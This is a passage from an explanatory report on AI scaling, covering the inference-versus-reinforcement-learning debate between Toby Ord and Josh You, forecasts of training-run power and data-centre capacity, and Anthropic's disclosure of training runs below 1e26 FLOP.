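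One reading of the same index leaves more room for a later slowdown. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the acceleration at the frontier was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. Many people credit that later acceleration to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up its reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, the industry has kept its pace partly because a second company was going through the same one-time scale-up, and Josh You's slowdown might still arrive once no company is still catching up.

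The slowdown that Josh You thought possible remains a conjecture, and there was little sign of it by the end of 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### The disagreement with Toby Ord

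Reinforcement learning can make a model better at using a given number of tokens, or it can teach the model to make good use of many more. The difference matters commercially because a company pays for training once but for long answers every time someone asks a question.

Ord argued that most of the benefit came from longer reasoning. According to Ord, Josh You objected that the increase in tokens was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling up reinforcement learning. Ord then looked for data.

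The first test, in Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model it was probably built on. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model was only 6 percentage points better at the same length. Letting it reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of advanced science questions and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

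This is good evidence about the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, but Josh You's claim was about what would happen after that step. Ord acknowledged that comparing successive generations of reasoning models was the more important test, and that outsiders lacked the data to do it cleanly.

Ord's later paper uses OpenAI's charts to get closer to an answer. On AIME, letting o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning only raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The comparison with o3 fits the same pattern, since o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning and matched o1 using about a third of the tokens.

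This result partly supports Josh You, since more reinforcement learning did make the next model better at the same answer length. But Ord argued that the improvement took an enormous amount of training. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. Once that training costs as much as pre-training, another millionfold increase is not feasible.

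The figure of a million depends on several rough conversions, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the most important one. OpenAI's charts have few points and cover early models, for which the company had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently. In a smaller experiment elsewhere, a better training method more than doubled the rate of improvement. The article, on which Josh You gave comments, accepts Ord's view that reinforcement learning improves results largely by making answers longer, especially on tasks that no earlier model could do at all.

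The cost of reaching a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of three rather than nine. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) later estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks.

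Token counts for the same task have fallen, which fits Josh You's view that the first surge was exceptional. But people also began using models for other tasks. Coding agents in 2026 process hundreds of thousands of tokens in an ordinary session, mostly by reprocessing earlier text, so Ord was right to expect heavy use at the frontier to remain expensive.

But longer reasoning can't fully replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, found that scores level off once a model has used enough tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any answer length. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much computing per answer. These figures cover all training, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement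 learning. They still count against Ord's suggestion that companies may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, as does the 21-point rise in the best index score in the year after his paper.

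## Did training runs grow as projected?

In August 2025 Josh You and David Owen forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They took the growth rate of training compute, which had increased by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2018, and divided it by the gains they expected in chip efficiency and run length.

### The forecast

Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year, chips become 33% more efficient and runs get 15% longer. Power then grows by

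4.5 ÷ 1.33 ÷ 1.15 = 2.9 times a year

The 33% is midway between the two estimates of chip progress, 26% and 40%, and the 15% is the middle of the 10 to 20% that You and Owen expected for run length. Their published range is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a median of 2.6, so this example is at the top. Most companies had trained their models with 16-bit numbers, and the example leaves out a switch to less precise 8-bit numbers, which could in theory double the computing done per watt. Spread over five years, a doubling lifts the yearly efficiency gain from 33% to 52%, and the result falls to 4.5 ÷ 1.52 ÷ 1.15 = 2.6, the median. The EPRI forecast uses 33% as its low case and 52% as its high one.

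The most debatable input is run length. Training runs had been getting 26 to 50% longer each year, and many large ones already took about 100 days. You and Owen expected this growth to slow, because rivals will overtake a company that trains one model for too long before it finishes. Even at 15% a year, runs would reach 200 days by 2030. The slowdown is the main reason they forecast faster growth in power than the past rate of 2.2 times a year. If companies keep their runs short and accept less compute, that extra growth disappears.

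Over five years, growth of 2.2 times a year multiplies power by about 52, and growth of 2.9 times a year multiplies it by about 205. The trend line from You and Owen was at roughly 80 megawatts at the start of 2025, which gives 4 to 16 gigawatts. Grok 3's data centre could draw 150 megawatts, and starting from there would have given 8 to 31 gigawatts, so the published range uses a fairly cautious starting point.

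The range does not account for limits on electricity supply, and You and Owen wrote that 10-gigawatt runs might not be feasible by 2030 even if companies wanted them. Epoch AI repeated that warning in its summary, especially for the upper end of the range. You and Owen also thought that fourfold growth in compute would have to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

### GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

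OpenAI broke the pattern in the same month, August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The model very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Josh You and Owen gave feedback on that article but didn't write it.

Reasoning training explains most of the drop. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, they could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

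OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training problems than it had, and Anthropic was already beating it at coding. OpenAI instead pushed reasoning training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because reasoning training would soon make up so much of the total compute that it could not keep growing without larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good training data or problems.

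One clue about GPT-6 comes from the pre-training losses that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026 for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reasoning training begins. It was 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A much bigger pre-training run would lower the loss, but so would better algorithms or data, so the numbers are consistent with Epoch AI's expectation but don't confirm it.

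The forecast by You and Owen covers the largest training runs, which by 2025 weren't necessarily producing the best models. Epoch AI noted that the record for training compute was growing fivefold a year, but most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and still didn't clearly beat its rivals. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it weakens the reason for record runs, since companies scaled up training because bigger runs reliably gave them better models.

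### Anthropic's runs under 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 made the gap much more obvious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish also revealed that most 2026 Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, and many with considerably less.

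A run of 1e26 FLOP is small by the standards of the forecast. At 35% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.3e18 FLOP an hour, so the run takes around 79 million chip-hours. The 100,000 chips that trained Grok 3 would finish it in 33 days. Spread over 100 days, it would take about 33,000 H100s and 50 megawatts, a third of the capacity of Grok 3's data centre. If the record had kept growing 4.2 times a year from Grok 3's 4e26, it would have reached nearly 6e27 by December 2026, more than fifty times Anthropic's limit.

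Somebody may still have done a training run of that size. Anthropic is only one company, and "most" allows for exceptions even there. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 1e26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The count also includes cheaper models, which nobody would expect to set a record.

A company also doesn't need its largest run to get its best model. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pre-training loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital cautions that small differences between companies don't mean much because the index scores come from different test configurations, but GPT-4.5 and o3 are from the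 same company.

Anthropic's remark that outsiders generally guess too high fits Nesov, who had guessed 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now thinks the true figure was lower. But it need not refer to Epoch AI, whose article on GPT-5 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at less than three times GPT-4's compute, or below about 6e25, which was already under Anthropic's line. (That model came out in 2025, so the disclosure doesn't test the estimate directly.)

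Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run above 1e26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research, because algorithms are improving so quickly. Josh You and Owen had responded to a version of this argument. They said that algorithms had improved about threefold a year for a decade while compute kept growing fourfold a year, and that better algorithms could encourage companies to scale up because each FLOP would achieve more.

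Anthropic has some stake in Kaplan's conclusion. Laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP to define frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 1e25. Evidence that powerful models fall below the current threshold helps its case. This is a reason to treat the prediction more cautiously than the disclosure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

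Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next model to January 2027. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, nearly four times as much as Grok 3 but only about a quarter of what growth of 4.2 times a year implies for that date. Nesov bases this guess on prices and hardware, as Josh You often does, and recently lowered it from 6e27 FLOP.

### The largest sites

The power forecast looks better for data centres than for training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the organisation's Ben Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, since xAI's first Colossus data centre opened in August 2024. Adjusting for You and Owen's efficiency gains of 33 to 52% a year gives power growth of about 2.2 to 2.5 times a year, in the lower half of their forecast range.

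If growth continues at that rate from Colossus's original 150 megawatts, the largest site will draw between 2 and 3.5 gigawatts at the start of 2028. Josh You and Owen expected training runs of 1 to 2 gigawatts that year, so at least one site should be large enough for such a run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It appears to be the gigawatt-scale Memphis site that You and Owen had listed, without a date, among xAI's plans.

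Their list, from August 2025, also gives an idea of how far single sites can go:

- OpenAI planned 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, by 2026.
- Meta planned 1.5 gigawatts in Louisiana by the end of 2027 and at least 2 by 2030, with the possibility of 5 at some later date.
- Amazon was building a campus for Anthropic in Indiana, starting at 450 megawatts and eventually reaching 2.2 gigawatts.
- OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates was to start at 200 megawatts and might grow to 5 gigawatts.

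No site on the list was larger than 5 gigawatts. Most of the forecast range lay above that, between 5 and 16 gigawatts, so a training run of that size would need either an unannounced site or several sites training one model together. Google DeepMind has already trained Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas. The sites must keep exchanging updates to the model, which takes longer over greater distances and requires a lot of optical fibre. Josh You and Owen thought this approach could get companies past local power limits, but it does not reduce the cost of the chips.

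A large site doesn't imply a large training run, either. Amazon could use the Indiana campus to train one enormous model, but it may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size turn out to be unnecessary. Josh You and Owen made this point and warned that companies might overbuild just to keep the option of larger runs open.

Josh You and Owen's trend implies that the largest training run at the start of 2027 would draw roughly 390 to 670 megawatts. Even at 390 megawatts, a 100-day run on H100s would perform about 8e26 FLOP, and newer chips would perform more. The biggest sites can supply that much power, but the models that Anthropic described needed perhaps an eighth of it at most. Even so, the trend was far below Anthropic's own projection. In March 2025 the company told the US government that frontier training would require networked clusters drawing 5 gigawatts by 2027.

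### Total AI capacity

You and Owen also projected the electricity needed for all AI computing, including inference and experiments. They estimated 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and thought more than 50 gigawatts in the US was plausible by 2030. Going from 5 to 50 gigawatts in five years requires growth of 58% a year.

The starting point of 10 gigawatts has held up well. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at that time. If its share of power was similar to its share of compute, the world total was between 13 and 19 gigawatts, which is roughly consistent with 10 gigawatts growing by 60 to 70% in a year.

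Growth since then has been faster than they needed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales. With chips becoming 40% more efficient, power use would have risen about 1.9-fold. Somala and You found an even sharper increase in Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the top of You's range for OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. The number of chips shipped rose by only about 65%, and higher performance per chip accounts for the rest, so the doubling in compute doesn't imply that power use doubled.

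Spending figures support the same conclusion. The most pessimistic of the EPRI scenarios came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which expected AI investment to rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032, enough for about 30 gigawatts in the US by 2030. By May 2026, Epoch AI said investment was already approaching $1 trillion. You and Owen calculated that $371 billion buys around 10 gigawatts, so $1 trillion would buy about 27. If half of that went to the US each year, the country would pass 50 gigawatts within four years even if spending stopped growing.

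This assumes the price of a gigawatt stays the same and the US keeps its half, which was itself a guess. Data centres also take time to build after a company pays for the chips, and a shortage of grid connections could delay them. But "more than 50 gigawatts" looked more likely at the end of 2026 than when Josh You and Owen wrote it.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

Total compute grew faster than projected, while the final runs at two of the leading companies seem to have grown much more slowly, or not at all. Both can be true because a final run uses only a small part of a developer's compute.

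Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost between $200 million and $500 million, or 4 to 10% of the 2024 total. OpenAI could shrink the final run for GPT-5 and still use more compute to develop it, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did both. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from press reports and an assumption about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over time.

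For Anthropic the difference is larger still. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $160 million. Josh You estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Ten runs at the 1e26 limit would cost $1.6 billion, or 4% of that. He also found that this spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, so the budgets have grown at the pace he and Owen expected for training runs.

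Much of the money pays for inference, and the rest pays for research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that one model generates to train another). Synthetic data makes the size of a final run harder to interpret. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's final run doesn't include the compute used to train the large model or generate the text.

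Anthropic published a partial breakdown of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). For the week of 13 to 20 July, it estimated that about 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research and development carried out by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither percentage separates experiments from final runs, and the balance could be very different in a week when the company was training a flagship model.

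The EPRI projections can hold only if final training runs take a growing share of the world's AI power. Grok 3's 150 megawatts was about 1.5% of the 10 gigawatts that You and Owen assumed for 2025. A run of 4 to 16 gigawatts would be 4 to 16% of the 100 gigawatts they thought plausible for 2030. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have put a smaller share of their compute into final runs and more into experiments and users' requests.

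AI companies could quickly start scaling up their training runs again. A run of 1e27 FLOP, two and a half times the size of Grok 3's, would cost Anthropic about two weeks of its current spending. Epoch AI made a similar point in 2025 about OpenAI, whose data centres had kept growing while its training runs had not, leaving plenty of room for a sudden jump. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows.
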